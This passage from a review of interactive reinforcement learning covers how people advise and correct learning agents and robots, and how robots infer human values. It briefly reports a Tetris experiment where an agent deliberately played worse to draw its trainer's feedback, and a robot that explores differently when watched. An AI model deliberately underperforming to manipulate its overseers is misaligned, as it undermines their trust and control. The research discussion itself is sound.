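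The teacher then steered the frog with the arrow keys until handing back control or finishing the attempt. The agent learned from these moves and their environment rewards as if it had chosen the moves itself. The teacher controls a whole stretch of actions instead of giving single pieces of advice. Under time pressure, this also lets the teacher correct the decision that led to a mistake instead of only the last step.

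The 49 teachers were college students, and most knew nothing about reinforcement learning. The researchers told them that the agent learned from positive and negative signals but did not explain how the game awarded points. Each teacher had ten minutes and a budget of 5,000 units of advice. After each session, the researchers continued the training 30 times without a teacher, which produced 1,470 trained agents. They compared these with agents taught by programs, 30 for each strategy.

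| Teacher | Advice budget | Final average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 26.38 |
| People with pause and rewind | 5,000 | 40.96 |
| Program, Ask Important with Correct Important | 5,000 | 41.78 |
| Program, Correct Important | 3,000 | 42.46 |
| Program, Advise Important | 5,000 | 44.80 |

People given ten minutes to teach produced about four fifths as much improvement as the best teaching program. The programs had a large advantage, because each used the best weights from earlier training on the same game and thresholds that the researchers had tuned. Human teachers are most useful when no such program exists.

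People gave less advice than the 5,000 units suggest. Whenever a teacher in control pressed no key, the system recorded "do nothing" as the action and counted it against the budget. Using the whole budget in ten minutes takes more than eight units per second, which is faster than most people could choose moves, yet most teachers used theirs up quickly. Many of the units must therefore have been recorded while teachers paused to think, and the agent learned from those too.

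The researchers also looked for signs of good teaching. Agents whose teachers stopped early, before episode 96, ended with an average of 41.89, compared with 39.98 for the others, but the difference was not significant. The researchers then compared agents by how well they played at the end of the session, when the average reward was 11.70. Contrary to their expectations, agents below that average finished higher, at 42.22, than those above it, at 39.27.

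Burn and colleagues suggest that the apparently worse teachers showed their agents more of the game, while the better ones concentrated on collecting rewards. They did not measure how much of the game each agent had seen, so this remains a guess. They report a p-value of 0.006, but groups of 30 agents shared the same teacher, and a test that treated those agents as independent would make the difference look more certain than it is. Still, an agent's score at the end of the session would have given its teacher little idea of how well it would eventually play.

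### Counting states or counting minutes

By this study's measure, human teaching required more attention than teaching by programs that used Correct Important or the joint strategy. Burn and colleagues argue that this measure is misleading. Their human teachers were finished after ten minutes, whereas a teaching program had to stay available throughout the training, even if it gave advice in fewer states. They argue that people lack the patience to watch an agent until it finishes learning, so any help must come in the short time they can concentrate.

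Part of the problem is how they adapted the measure. They counted the share of states in which the teacher gave advice, which leaves out the states where the teacher watched but gave none. Amir and colleagues' original measures, the number of states assessed and the length of the teaching, would have shown how short these sessions were.

But the number of states the agent meets and the number of episodes still leave out some of a person's effort. Neither increases when a teacher pauses Frogger for 20 seconds to look for the decisive mistake. Measuring the teacher's time in minutes would include that pause. To find out how disruptive the teaching is, a study would also have to measure what people could get done between moments of teaching.

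In the Frogger study, a program played the teacher in the joint strategy, so the comparison doesn't show how well people would respond to a student's calls.

### Getting a person's attention

Behaving badly might help an agent attract its trainer's attention. Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this in *How humans teach agents*, in which people trained a Tetris program with praise and blame. In one group, the program chose worse moves whenever its trainer gave feedback less often. In another, it always chose the move it predicted the trainer would like best.

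Across all trainers, the amount of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups, and the agents that misbehaved learned significantly less. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, misbehaviour seemed to draw more feedback, but the difference was borderline significant and the groups had only 10 and 16 people. The extra feedback brought these agents no clear benefit. The researchers suspect that it mostly taught them to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, which does little to help them find the best move.

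A robot can also adjust its behaviour to whether anyone is watching. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, extends policy shaping in this way. While a person is watching, the robot divides its choices equally between actions the person has never seen and actions they have approved. When it is alone, it keeps to approved actions wherever it can. A robot that puts away dishes would therefore try new movements mainly when someone could stop it from breaking a glass.

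In a simulated task of pushing a cup across a table, this raised total reward during learning by 44 percent over ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched only 20 of 100 episodes. The gain was only 6 percent when the teacher watched throughout. In a test with a real robot and ten people, the differences were not statistically significant.

### A robot that asks for attention

The person still had to decide when to watch. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, gave this decision to the robot. It asks for attention when two conditions hold:

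1. It has taken at least a set number of actions since its last request.
2. No action in its current state has received more approvals than disapprovals.

The first condition guarantees the person a break. The second means that the robot stops asking about a state once it knows one acceptable action there. (The paper's printed pseudocode reverses the second condition, but the explanation in the text and the results both fit the version given here.)

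Unlike Ask Important, this rule does not depend on the robot's Q-values, so it works from the first state. But it treats harmless and dangerous states the same way. A single mistaken approval can also stop the robot from asking about a state, at least until someone happens to disapprove of that action.

In simulation, a robot had to sort four cups by colour into two boxes. The researchers compared the new method, in which the robot chose when to call for attention, with a version that called at regular intervals. Averaged over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes, the robot using the new method needed attention for 18.7 actions per run, compared with 184.7 for the one with regular calls. Its total reward during learning was also 11 percent higher.

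Twelve people then taught a real robot the same task while copying lists of words by hand at another table. Each person tried three versions, in which the robot took 12 actions of about a minute each. In one version, people decided when to go over to the robot, and in the other two, the robot called them.

| Who decides when the person watches | Actions judged | Words copied |
| --- | --- | --- |
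| The person | 5.83 | 76.75 |
| The robot, at regular intervals | 4.00 | 120.17 |
| The robot, when it lacks an approved action | 3.00 | 136.25 |

With the selective robot, people copied 77.5 percent more words than when they decided themselves when to check on the robot, and they gave 48.5 percent less feedback. Regular calls alone accounted for 43 of the 59.5 additional words, so most of the gain did not come from choosing the right moments. Much of it seems to come from sparing people the decision and from calling them less often than they would have come by themselves.

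The robot learned about equally well in all three versions. The researchers continued the training in simulation from where each person had left off and found no significant difference. Twelve actions were probably too few to show a difference, so the study is better evidence about people's time than about the robot's learning. People found the selective robot slightly less annoying, but this difference was not significant either.

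The study supports the half of Amir and colleagues' proposed approach in which the student calls for attention. It doesn't test the other half, in which the teacher decides whether a state needs advice, because people judged the robot's action whenever it called. Their other task, copying words, wasn't urgent, and the robot waited until they arrived, which a car calling its driver before a dangerous junction couldn't do.

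### What teachers believe about a learner

A teacher who decides whether to step in has to guess what the student already knows. People form these beliefs quickly. Many of Sophie's trainers noticed that the agent seemed to improve in sudden stages, as Q-learning agents often appear to, and gave more rewards once they saw their feedback was working. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects after realising this made no difference.

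In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) studied people's beliefs about an agent's learning separately from teaching. They interviewed nine people, then showed 34 others videos of two learning agents: a cleaning robot that had to avoid furniture and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each agent had learned closely followed its actual progress.

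Their explanations were less reliable. One interviewee thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. In the larger study, 27 statements attributed learning to some form of reasoning, such as dividing the room into four quarters and searching them in turn. Other statements were close to the truth. Saying that a robot chooses actions by their expected outcome is a fair description of an agent that compares Q-values. The questions may have encouraged people to attribute a mind to the robot, since they were about its goals and knowledge. The viewers also couldn't teach the robot, so the study can't show how their beliefs would have affected their advice.

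*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) examines this connection in a review of 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some of the experiments, the robot followed a script and learned nothing from the person, but its gaze and reactions made it seem to be learning. People responded by exaggerating their movements and changing the timing of their demonstrations.

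Such a mistake can lead people to teach too little or too much. A driver who thinks the car has learned to handle a junction may stop watching there too early, while one who sees no sign of progress may keep repeating a lesson the car has already learned. A review by Dallas and colleagues found the second problem in systems that collect all the teaching before learning from it. In one such study, people gave redundant demonstrations because they could not see what the robot still lacked. They gave more useful ones, with less mental effort, when the robot learned during the session and asked for the examples it needed. The review was not systematic and covers few papers, but its finding agrees with the word-copying experiment, in which people left to themselves gave the robot more feedback than it needed.

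## Teaching a robot by taking over control

A robot that moves continuously is hard to teach by naming one action at a time. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on wheels that acts ten times a second. Each action consists of up to 17 numbers, which set the speed of the base, the movement of each hand and the position of each gripper. Nobody could dictate these numbers fast enough, but a person can take over and steer the robot with a hand-held controller for a few seconds before giving control back, much as the Frogger teachers did with the arrow keys.

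In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues classify this kind of remote steering as a correction. A correction can take less effort than a full demonstration if only a small part of the robot's behaviour needs to change, but the teacher has to identify the error accurately.

### How small errors add up

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way for a robot to learn from a person's control. The person demonstrates the whole task, and the robot learns to predict the person's action in each situation. But the demonstrations may not show how to recover from a small mistake. A skilled driver, for example, stays in the middle of the road, so the demonstrations contain no examples of steering back from the edge. A robot that drifts toward the edge has nothing to imitate and will probably make another mistake.

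*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a wrong action in the states the expert visits, and T the number of steps in the task. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be Tε. But an early mistake can spoil all the steps after it, so the upper bound on the expected number is T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10.

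Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects examples in the states the learner itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the expert's actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert gives the right action for every state it reaches.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains again on the whole collection.
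4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat.

The learner's mistakes now lead it to the states where it needs examples. The bound on the extra cost becomes uTε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. This u is close to Torrey and Taylor's state importance. It is small if the expert can always recover within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if one mistake can ruin the task, and then the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

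Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps by a human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., behavioural cloning often left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's examples included these situations, so Mario learned to get free.

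### Takeovers that the person starts

In DAgger, the expert gives the right action while the learner is at least partly in control, so a human driver's steering has no effect or only an occasional one. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people experience this as a delay in the controls and change how they steer, which makes their examples worse.

In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the car drive and takes full control when it gets into a situation they consider unsafe. They steer it back to safety and then hand control back. The car learns only from these takeovers and the initial demonstrations.

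Kelly and colleagues tested this with a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 of the expert's actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, cars learned faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or behavioural cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner controlled more of the driving. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had begun to affect the driver, but did not test this separately.

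Like teacher-initiated advising, HG-DAgger has the drawback that the person must watch all the time. They must also react quickly enough to prevent an accident.

### Takeovers that the robot requests

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot ask a human to take over when its situation is novel or risky. It trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the human examples and measures novelty by how much the copies' actions vary. Risk is 1 minus the robot's estimated chance of reaching the goal, with that chance discounted for delay. The risk test can catch moments that are familiar but difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg.

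The person sets a limit α on the share of steps at which the robot should ask. Each threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the scores in the states the robot has visited. For example, with α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, the novelty threshold is the score that only 100 states exceed. This avoids the trial and error that Amir and colleagues used to find thresholds.

But the limit applies to each test separately, so the total can be twice as high. In a simulated task with α = 0.01, the robot asked for help because of novelty in 1.15 percent of steps and because of risk in 0.79 percent, for a total of almost 2 percent.

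The robot takes control back when its proposed action is close to the person's and its estimated risk is below the median for the states it has visited. This test is much stricter than the one for asking for help, so takeovers are longer but less frequent.

The simulated task was to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. The table shows the average workload in successful training episodes and the trained robot's success rate without help.

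| Method | Takeovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | – | – | 24% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% |

Removing either the novelty test or the risk test lowered ThriftyDAgger's success rate to 49 percent, so using both helped. However, the robot received more than twice as many human actions per episode with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, and part of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from these extra examples.

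Hoque and colleagues calculate the person's workload as

C × (L + I)

where C is the number of takeovers, I the number of human actions in each, and L the time lost by switching in and out, measured in steps. By this formula, ThriftyDAgger was less work than HG-DAgger only if each switch cost more than about 38 steps, over a third of a typical episode.

The benefit was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots at once. On average, they achieved 9.2 successes with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, they also took over less often (7.9 times versus 10.6) and gave fewer actions (179 versus 198). They had time to play a memory card game between its requests, whereas HG-DAgger required them to watch all three robots constantly.

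### Takeovers in reinforcement learning

All the DAgger methods teach the robot to imitate, so it learns to copy clumsy corrections too. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. In its system, HIL-SERL, a classifier uses camera images to reward the robot only when the task is complete. The robot could practise for a very long time without getting this reward, so a person first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and then takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or into trouble.

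The system keeps two stores of experience. The first holds the demonstrations and the takeovers, and the second holds the takeovers and everything the robot did by itself. Each training batch takes half its examples from each store, which gives the human examples extra weight. If the first store contains 4,000 steps and the second 20,000, a step from a takeover is drawn six times as often as one of the robot's own.

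Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that repeatedly finish the task for the robot, especially early in training, because the robot then overestimates its Q-values and its training can become unstable. They found that the robot improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

They trained robots on 12 separate tasks, and each trained robot succeeded in all 100 of its test trials. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except fitting a timing belt. The table compares some of these robots with ones that learned by imitation.

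| Task | Training time (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping in a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

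Across all the tasks, robots trained by imitation succeeded 49.7 percent of the time. For most tasks, these robots used HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers, so HIL-SERL's higher success rate came from how its robots learned. HIL-SERL robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. People took over less often as the HIL-SERL robots improved, and eventually stopped. With HG-DAgger, the need for takeovers did not fall consistently.

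Takeovers mattered more in some tasks than in others. Luo and colleagues also trained robots with 200 demonstrations and no takeovers. These robots flipped the object every time, but they inserted the memory card in only 48 percent of trials and never assembled the dashboard. The last two tasks require the robot to keep adjusting its movements to what it sees. For the Jenga task, people gave only demonstrations, since correcting the robot in the middle of a whip stroke would have been impractical.

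### Learning from the takeover itself

A person taking over is also evidence that the robot was doing badly. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward at the start of each takeover. The robot can learn from this even if the person's correction is poor, because it learns to avoid whatever made the person step in.

A takeover does not clearly show which of the robot's actions was the mistake. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not the person took over at that moment. People tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while.

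People's corrections were often poor as well. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the number of steps to the goal after each action, using a fully trained program as the standard. After a person's correction, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for full demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal.

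Their own method, Q-OIL, from November 2026, therefore treats takeovers mainly as suggestions about where to explore. The robot receives a bonus b for each step under human control. With ordinary Q-values, the robot would come to value the behaviour that led to the takeover. If b = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and there is no other reward, a takeover of one step is worth 0.5, the robot's action just before it 0.45, and the one before that 0.405.

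Q-OIL avoids this with two sets of Q-values, which it updates toward different targets:

Task value: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Optimistic value: r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The robot improves its policy using the optimistic values. Both targets use the task values for future steps, so the bonus counts only for the step in which the robot received it. In the example, the takeover is still worth 0.5, but the robot's earlier actions are worth 0. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus affects a smaller share of the training data.

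Teegavarapu and colleagues tested Q-OIL on three tasks with a real robot arm (putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg). They report 10 to 50 percent higher success than with other methods and almost 30 percent less human effort. HIL-SERL did not learn these tasks within the training limit of 10,000 steps. This suggests that Q-OIL makes better use of a short training period, though it doesn't contradict HIL-SERL's perfect scores elsewhere.

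They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained model that controlled two arms. The table compares it with the same method without the bonus.

| Task | Method | Success rate | Steps under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Without bonus | 0% | 25.2% |
| | Q-OIL | 50% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Without bonus | 30% | 23.8% |
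| | Q-OIL | 70% | 10.7% |

With Q-OIL, the robot performed better on both tasks and needed less human effort. The backpack result is stronger evidence because it comes from 30 test episodes. The pouring result comes from only ten, so chance could explain a difference of four successes. Even with Q-OIL, the robot failed at the backpack task half the time.

The study is also relevant to the many experiments that use a simulated teacher. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning methods by how well they worked with four real people on two tasks. The ranking was the same with a simulated teacher that stepped in when progress stalled, but different with one that reacted to individual bad actions, which is closer to how Correct Important works.

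### Replacing the person with programs

UniIntervene++, the system that Lin and colleagues presented in October 2026, leaves most of the correcting to programs. At each decision point, it chooses one of three ways to control the robot:

- The robot follows the policy it is learning.
- A correction program steers the gripper back to a point on the path of a successful demonstration.
- A task program carries out a plan made of simple movements, based on where the objects seem to be.

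The system learns a value for each option, much as a student learns Q-values for its moves, and usually picks the option with the highest value. It receives a small penalty for using either program and for running any option for a long time. It periodically runs the robot without the programs for a while, because it could otherwise fail to detect that the robot has improved. These periods get longer if the robot does well. A person can still take over for safety.

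Lin and colleagues compared the system with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. Training with UniIntervene++ took 29 to 131 minutes.

| Task | HIL-SERL: success | HIL-SERL: steps under human control | UniIntervene++: success | UniIntervene++: steps under human control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a ring | 83.33% | 39.15% | 88.33% | 0.30% |
| Inserting a tube | 85.00% | 39.65% | 91.67% | 2.58% |
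| Inserting a USB plug | 90.00% | 51.68% | 96.67% | 0.96% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.00% | 63.11% | 86.67% | 0.01% |
| Folding a towel | 75.00% | 76.57% | 85.00% | 0.00% |
| Average | 83.67% | 54.03% | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The robot did at least as well on every task with almost no human control. Each success rate comes from 60 test episodes, so the difference on the whiteboard-wiping task is one episode. The earlier version, UniIntervene, did slightly better on that task, at 90 percent, but people controlled 10.9 percent of its steps. Automation doesn't always preserve performance. With AutoSERL, another system that corrects the robot automatically, human control fell to 14.29 percent of steps, but average success was only 73.67 percent.

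The robot still needed about as much help with UniIntervene++ as with HIL-SERL. The two programs and the person together controlled 56 percent of the training steps. Lin and colleagues tried removing the task program in two tasks, moving the ring and folding the towel, and the robot never succeeded in either. The 0.77 percent leaves out any work needed to prepare such a program for a new task.

Like the measure in the Frogger study, this figure leaves out the time people spend watching without stepping in. The study therefore shows a large reduction in human control, but doesn't show whether attention, as Amir and colleagues measure it, also fell.

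### Another meaning of "value alignment"

Gong and colleagues call part of their October 2026 method "Expert-Guided Value Alignment". The values in this name are the robot's Q-values, not human values. When a person corrects the robot, the method compares the Q-value of the person's action with that of the robot's own action in the same situation. It then adjusts the Q-values to reduce

log(1 + exp(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action)))

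If the robot's action has a Q-value of 0.6 and the person's has 0.4, the loss is about 0.80. If the Q-values are swapped, the loss falls to about 0.60. Training reduces the loss, so the robot learns to rate the person's action higher than its own.

The full method raised average success on three tasks from 39.2 to 75 percent after 25 to 40 minutes of training, and people were controlling the robot in less than 20 percent of the data. The robot reached 95 percent at placing an object and 90 percent at sweeping up litter, but only 40 percent at the longer task of picking something up and putting it down elsewhere. Most of the improvement on the two shorter tasks came from learning separate corrections for the base and the arms. "Value alignment" added 7.5 percentage points, or three more successes in 40 trials.

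The environment reward in these tasks depends only on whether the robot succeeds, and the extra term makes the robot prefer the operator's movements. If the operator habitually steered it too close to bystanders, the robot would also learn to prefer those movements.

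## What advice tells an agent about human values

Action advice leaves the environment reward unchanged, and Amir and colleagues treated that reward as correct. Their teacher had learned from the same game score as the student, so their strategies could differ but their goal was the same. A person who teaches a household robot may care about things the reward leaves out, in which case the person's advice conflicts with the reward.

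### Advice that wears off

Suppose a robot is carrying dishes to the dining table and a rug lies in the way. The robot earns a reward of 10 for crossing the rug and 8 for going around it, which takes longer. The reward leaves out the damage from crossing, which the owner would count as a loss of 3. Crossing is therefore worth 7 to the owner and going around is worth 8, so the owner advises going around.

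Each trip is a single decision, so the Sarsa update moves the Q-value part of the way toward the reward. With α = 0.5 and starting values of 0, the value of going round rises to 4, 6, 7 and eventually about 8 while the owner gives advice. The value of crossing stays at 0 because the robot never crosses. At this point, the robot appears to have learned to spare the rug.

When the advice ends, the robot still explores now and then.

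| Times the robot has crossed | Q-value of crossing | Q-value of going round | Preferred route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | round |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | round |
| 2 | 7.5 | 8 | round |
| 3 | 8.75 | 8 | across |

If the robot acts at random 5 percent of the time, it tries crossing on about one trip in 40, so after roughly 120 trips it will switch to crossing nearly every time. More advice would only delay the switch. Zhan and Taylor proved that limited advice cannot change a student's final performance, which is reassuring if the teacher is bad. But the proof also applies to a good teacher who knows something the reward omits.

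A robot that never explored would keep going round, but only because it had not learned that crossing brings more reward. One that had practised before the owner bought it would already know this and would cross as soon as the owner stopped advising it. Using a trained program as the teacher wouldn't help either if the program had learned from the same reward, because it would also prefer crossing.

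### States the student does not flag

The joint procedure adds another problem, because the student decides when the teacher looks. Suppose the rug is an antique and crossing it does damage worth 300. The owner's values are now −290 for crossing and 8 for going round. The gap of 298 is above the teacher's threshold of 200 in the Pac-Man experiment. But the robot's own values are still 10 and 8, and its gap of 2 is below the student's threshold of 50, so it doesn't call the owner, who never sees the state.

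More practice doesn't solve this, though it helped the Pac-Man students call at better moments. It makes the robot's Q-values more accurate, but they measure the wrong thing. A network with several heads would help only briefly, because all the heads learn from the same reward and their estimates converge. The rug also soon becomes familiar. With Ask Uncertain, the robot would call the owner, because a difference of 2 is below the threshold of 30, but it would also call wherever the choice of route hardly matters.

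Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) studied a similar failure with a different cause in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*. A car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles may have no way to represent an ambulance. It can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from any other road, so it confidently drives on instead of pulling over. They define a blind spot as a perceived state that corresponds to at least one real situation where the agent's action would be unacceptable.

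The robot in the rug example can see the rug, but its reward is missing a term. Neither agent can find its error by examining its own estimates, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues use outside feedback to train a classifier that predicts where the blind spots are. This can work if the blind spots correlate with something the agent does perceive. For example, a car that can't recognise ambulances may still detect a vehicle's size and colour. One report of an unacceptable action is enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but many reports of acceptable actions don't prove the state safe, because the dangerous situation may not have come up yet.

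One experiment used a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly between pipes. The bird loses 100 points for flying high near a copper pipe, but it can't tell copper from steel. A program that could distinguish the two served as the teacher, and it accepted actions slightly worse than the best one.

| When the bird asks what to do | Share of actions it asks about | Average reward |
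| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0% | −316.17 |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | 14% | −125.44 |
| At blind spots learned from differences with demonstrations | 23% | −186.46 |
| The same, after the teacher has cleared acceptable differences | 5% | −373.46 |
| Always | 100% | 12.66 |

With corrections, the bird avoided more than half of the loss while asking about one action in seven. Demonstrations were less useful because a good player stays low near copper pipes from the start and never shows what happens higher up. In the version where the teacher approved acceptable differences, the bird learned that the early states were safe, didn't ask there, and ended up flying high.

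The same approach could help when the reward is missing a term, since the owner would tend to object when a rug was visible. But the owner would first have to watch the robot in states the robot had not flagged.

### Advice as evidence about the goal

A student can also use advice to work out what the teacher wants. Suppose the robot knows that crossing might do damage worth 3, and gives a probability of 0.5 to the owner minding. An owner who minds would advise going round with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't would do so with probability 0.1. After one piece of advice, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the owner minds:

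0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Before the advice, the robot valued crossing at 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 8.5 and going round at 8, so it would have crossed. Now it values crossing at 10 − 0.9 × 3 = 7.3, which is less than going round. Crossing the rug again wouldn't undo this, because the robot would earn 10 whether or not the owner minded.

The robot can also apply what it has learned to other rooms. In a room where going round the rug earns only 6, it would cross the rug, and the owner would agree, since crossing is worth 7 to them. A robot that had only memorised "go round rugs" would wrongly go round.

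But this only works if the robot has considered the right explanation. If it gives a probability of 0 to the owner minding, no amount of advice will change that. It also needs to know how bad the damage would be and how reliable the advice is. Going round is the better choice only when the probability that the owner minds exceeds two thirds. If the likelihoods were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, one piece of advice would raise the probability to only 0.6, and the robot would still cross. A second, independent piece would raise it to 0.69, just enough for the robot to go round.

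People's mistakes also matter if they are not random. Evans, in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, gives the example of someone who smokes every week but wants to quit. A method that assumes people act on their preferences apart from random slips will infer that this person wants to smoke. Evans reports that these inferences can be arbitrarily wrong even in simple problems involving procrastination or temptation, although a method that models the bias can recover the true preferences.

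### A game in which only the person knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a general definition of value alignment. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a person's actions, the reward function the person seems to be maximising. A robot that adopted this function as its own would watch a person make coffee every morning and conclude that it should get coffee for itself. In the cooperative version, the robot aims to maximise the person's reward while learning what that reward is.

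The game starts with a random draw of θ, the numbers that define the person's reward function. The person knows θ, but the robot only knows how likely each possible value is. At each step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and observe what the other one did. They share a single reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H the person's action and a_R the robot's action. In the rug example, θ would be how much the person minds the damage. The game includes no extra reward for teaching or learning. The person has a reason to teach because a robot that knows θ is more useful, and the robot has a reason to learn because it can't otherwise tell which actions help.

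Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, not the whole history of the game. This makes the best policies still hard to compute, but much easier than in cooperative games in general. The proof assumes that the person and the robot can coordinate their policies before they start, which the researchers acknowledge may not be feasible with real people.

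A person who does a task as well as possible may be teaching it badly. In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples.

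| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, which is a clear preference for staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's better guess. This is better than making two staples whenever 92(1 − θ) is less than 51, or θ is above about 0.446. By symmetry, it is better than making two paperclips whenever θ is below about 0.554.

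Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot through a grid with better and worse areas, using 500 random reward functions for each condition. If the simulated person went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned little about the rest of the map. It later earned 11.3 points less than it would have with full knowledge of the reward. If the person chose a route that also showed other good areas, the loss fell to 0.2. With ten features in the reward function instead of three, the loss was 16.1 for the direct route and 4.3 for the route that showed more areas.

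The same consideration would change when a teacher should give advice. Torrey and Taylor's rules pick states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, which aren't always the states where advice reveals most about the goal. If going round the rug earned 11 and crossing it earned 10, the owner would advise going round whether or not they cared about damage to the rug, so the robot couldn't learn from the advice whether they did. It could learn this only where the right choice depends on whether the owner cares.

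### Whether the person is trying to teach

To interpret someone's actions, a robot has to know whether the person is trying to inform it. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) gave the robot a model of a person who chooses informative actions. In their example, a person wants to make soup but the robot believes they want salad, and the person waits instead of chopping spinach. A robot that expects hints reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach. The robot fails to work out that the person wants soup if it assumes they act as though the robot already knew the recipe.

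In a simulation with four recipes, a simulated person and a robot made the right dish 97 percent of the time when the person gave hints and the robot expected them, compared with 46 percent under standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the simulated person was much more erratic, the rates were 29 and 24 percent. The simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed, so these figures show how much hints can help when the robot understands them correctly. Fisac and colleagues point out that several conventions can be equally consistent. For example, a person could press a blue button to request a red object, as long as the robot expected that.

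*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when a robot misjudges whether a person is literal, and just pursues the goal, or pedagogic, and acts to inform the robot. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether walking on the grass is allowed, and sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes the pavement half the time, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's fine.

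Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes a literal person now gives a two-thirds probability that the grass is forbidden, while one that assumes a pedagogic person becomes certain of it. If the person was literal and the grass was allowed, the second robot is certain of something false. If the person was pedagogic, the first robot makes a milder error, since it is only less confident than it could be.

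Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing U(person, robot) for that payoff, with the robot described by what it assumes about the person, they showed:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

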